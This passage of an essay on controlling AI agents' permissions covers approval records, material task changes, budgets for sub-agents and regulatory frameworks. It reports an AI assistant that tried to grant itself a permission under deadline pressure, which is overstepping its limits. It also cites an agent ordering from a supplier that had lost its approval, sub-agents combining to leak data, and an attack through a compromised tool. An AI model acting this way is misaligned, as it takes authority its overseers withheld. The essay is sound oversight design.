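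The essay also proposes autonomy certificates. A third party, such as a government institute or a nonprofit, would certify the highest level at which a particular agent may operate in a particular environment. The developer would submit the agent with an "autonomy case" (evidence that it behaves at that level and no higher), and the third party would run its own tests. The certificate would need renewal if the developer changed the model, prompts, tools or environment, although minor changes could go through a faster review.

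The migration company could use a certificate to judge whether the agent it rents is likely to ask before it acts, but the suggested test for assigning a level doesn't quite measure this. The test starts with no help and adds user involvement until the agent's success rate reaches a chosen threshold. That measures how much help the agent needs, whereas the level is supposed to describe how much involvement its designers built in. An agent that would always ask before spending money might pass every task alone and receive level 5. To certify an upper limit, testers would have to give the agent chances to proceed without asking and count how often it does.

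### Who can say yes

An agent should not be able to grant itself more permission. Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn't give an AI agent unlimited authority* describes a test of an AI office assistant whose job was to file requests for access. When a tester mentioned that a dashboard's owner was away and the deadline was the next day, the assistant tried to change the permission directly instead of filing a request, although nobody had attacked it or told it to do this.

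The company requires approval for large purchases because it doesn't want to rely on the agent's judgement alone. If the agent could approve them, its approval would repeat any mistake in its decision to buy. A line in the agent's notes saying that the lead has agreed isn't enough, since it might come from a faulty summary. The harness should look for the approval in a record that the agent can't write to. For riskier requests, the confirmation should need something the agent can't produce, such as a fingerprint or a tap on a passkey.

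One approval should cover one request and expire if the agent doesn't use it. Permission to buy 100 dollars of server time tonight doesn't allow another 100 tomorrow. The harness should also check that the order matches the request. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* notes that earlier research has shown that the action a user approves can differ from the one that follows.

The person who approves a request must have authority over the relevant limit. The project lead can approve a 100-dollar purchase within the budget, but if the finance director set the 500-dollar cap, only the finance director can raise it. The sales team can't widen the agent's permissions, however urgently it wants the old system to stay up. Narrowing those permissions is safer than widening them, so the company could let many more people pause or restrict the agent.

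### When a workaround becomes a new task

An agent can keep pursuing its assigned goal and still end up doing a task nobody authorised. Soto (2026), in *When One Task Becomes Another*, proposes that an agent should need new outside authorisation whenever its task changes materially. The system around the agent would decide whether the next action is permitted, so the agent's drive to finish would not determine what it may do.

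It is hard to decide which changes are material. For the migration, the harness could require new approval if a step would give the agent new access, send data to someone new, spend money for a purpose nobody has approved, or alter something outside the job. If the import service keeps failing, the agent could retry with smaller batches without new approval, because it would still be doing the same task. Sending the records to an outside conversion service would need approval, even if the resulting database were identical, because another company would receive the customers' data.

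*Let the Agent Do It?* explains that agents are designed to look for another path after a refusal. This is often useful, but it can look like overreach if the person objected to the aim and not only to the method. A cheaper supplier may be welcome if the lead refused the 100 dollars because the price was too high, but not if the lead doesn't want to spend more on speed. The lead should give the reason when refusing, and an agent that can't tell what the reason is should ask before trying another supplier.

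Small steps can also add up to a new task, even if no single step looks like one. Huang (2026), in *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why*, argues that people authorise tasks, systems control individual operations, and harm shows up in outcomes. A record might contain 47 approvals without showing their combined effect. The company could therefore have the agent stop for a review after it spends a certain amount or changes a certain number of tables, even if somebody approved every step.

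An agent can change while its task stays the same. Wee's *Agentic AI and the Ship of Theseus* describes a business that lets an agent place orders of up to £50,000 with approved suppliers. The agent checks a live register before each order, until an update makes it faster by relying on each supplier's status when the supplier first joined. Months later, the agent orders £40,000 of goods from a supplier that has since lost its approval. The account and the spending limit are the same, but the update removed a safeguard the business relied on.

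Wee compares this with a rule in the *Restatement* that ends a human agent's authority when circumstances change so much that the agent should conclude the principal would no longer agree. A company can set a similar rule by listing in its record which updates may go ahead and which need a new decision. A correction to the report's formatting could go ahead, while a new model or the removal of a price check would pause the migration until the lead approves the change. If the list is too strict, every minor patch from the vendor will stop the run.

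### Passing permission to sub-agents

The migration agent may create sub-agents to copy several tables at once, if its instructions allow it. None of them should have more permission than the agent that created it. If E is the agent's envelope and Eᵢ is the envelope of sub-agent i, then

Eᵢ ⊆ E for every i

This condition doesn't protect a shared limit. Suppose the agent has 335 dollars left and creates three sub-agents, each with a limit of 200. Every limit is smaller than the agent's own, but together they allow 600 dollars of spending. If b₀ is the amount the agent keeps for itself and b₁ to bₙ are the sub-agents' budgets, the company also needs

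b₀ + b₁ + … + bₙ ≤ 335

Alternatively, every purchase could draw on the monitor's running total, which avoids leaving money stranded with a sub-agent that doesn't need it.

Access rights need similar care. OpenFGA's *Task-Based Authorization*, part of the documentation for an open-source permission system, recommends giving agents access to specific actions only when necessary, with no permanent permissions. OpenFGA also separates two checks, one on whether the user has access and one on whether the task has permission. If U is what the user may do, T is what the task permits and S is what the agent has passed on, a sub-agent may do only what is in all three:

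U ∩ T ∩ S

The project lead may well have the right to delete old records, but deletion isn't part of the task, so neither the agent nor its sub-agents receive that right. Each layer of delegation can only keep or remove permissions.

These checks have to run automatically. Help Net Security's *Your IAM was built for humans, AI agents don't care* (2026) points out that some sub-agents exist for only seconds, so registering and reviewing each one like an employee would leave behind unused accounts. It recommends authorising each action as it arises and recording which agent is acting and on whose behalf. For sub-agents, that record should include the whole chain of delegation back to the company. If the company withdraws the migration agent's permission, the sub-agents' permissions must end too, or some of them will keep working after a stop order.

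A sub-agent that needs more can ask the agent above it, which may share what it has left but must refer anything further to the lead. Even then, two sub-agents could together do something forbidden without either exceeding its own permissions. For example, one that reads customer records and another that sends email could pass private data to a supplier. A monitor would have to follow both to catch this.

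### What public rules require

The European Union's AI Act (2024) requires makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to override the system, stop it safely, and stay aware of their own tendency to rely on it too much. The Act doesn't require them to approve every action. These duties don't yet apply, and moving a customer database probably wouldn't count as a high-risk use.

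Singapore's voluntary Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, which its government published in January 2026, advises organisations to limit an agent's autonomy and access in advance and to define the important points at which a person must approve the agent's actions. In the United States, the AI Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), also voluntary, recommends that organisations define, assess and document their human oversight. NIST wrote it in 2023, before such agents were common, and has since begun work on standards for them.

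Six cybersecurity agencies from five countries also issued joint guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). In its example, as Wee describes it, nobody re-evaluates a purchasing agent's broad privileges after it is first deployed, and an attacker later exploits the agent through a compromised tool. None of these documents sets a spending threshold or specifies how often an agent should ask, so the company has to choose its own 50-dollar limit and check during the week whether the lead is still reading the requests.
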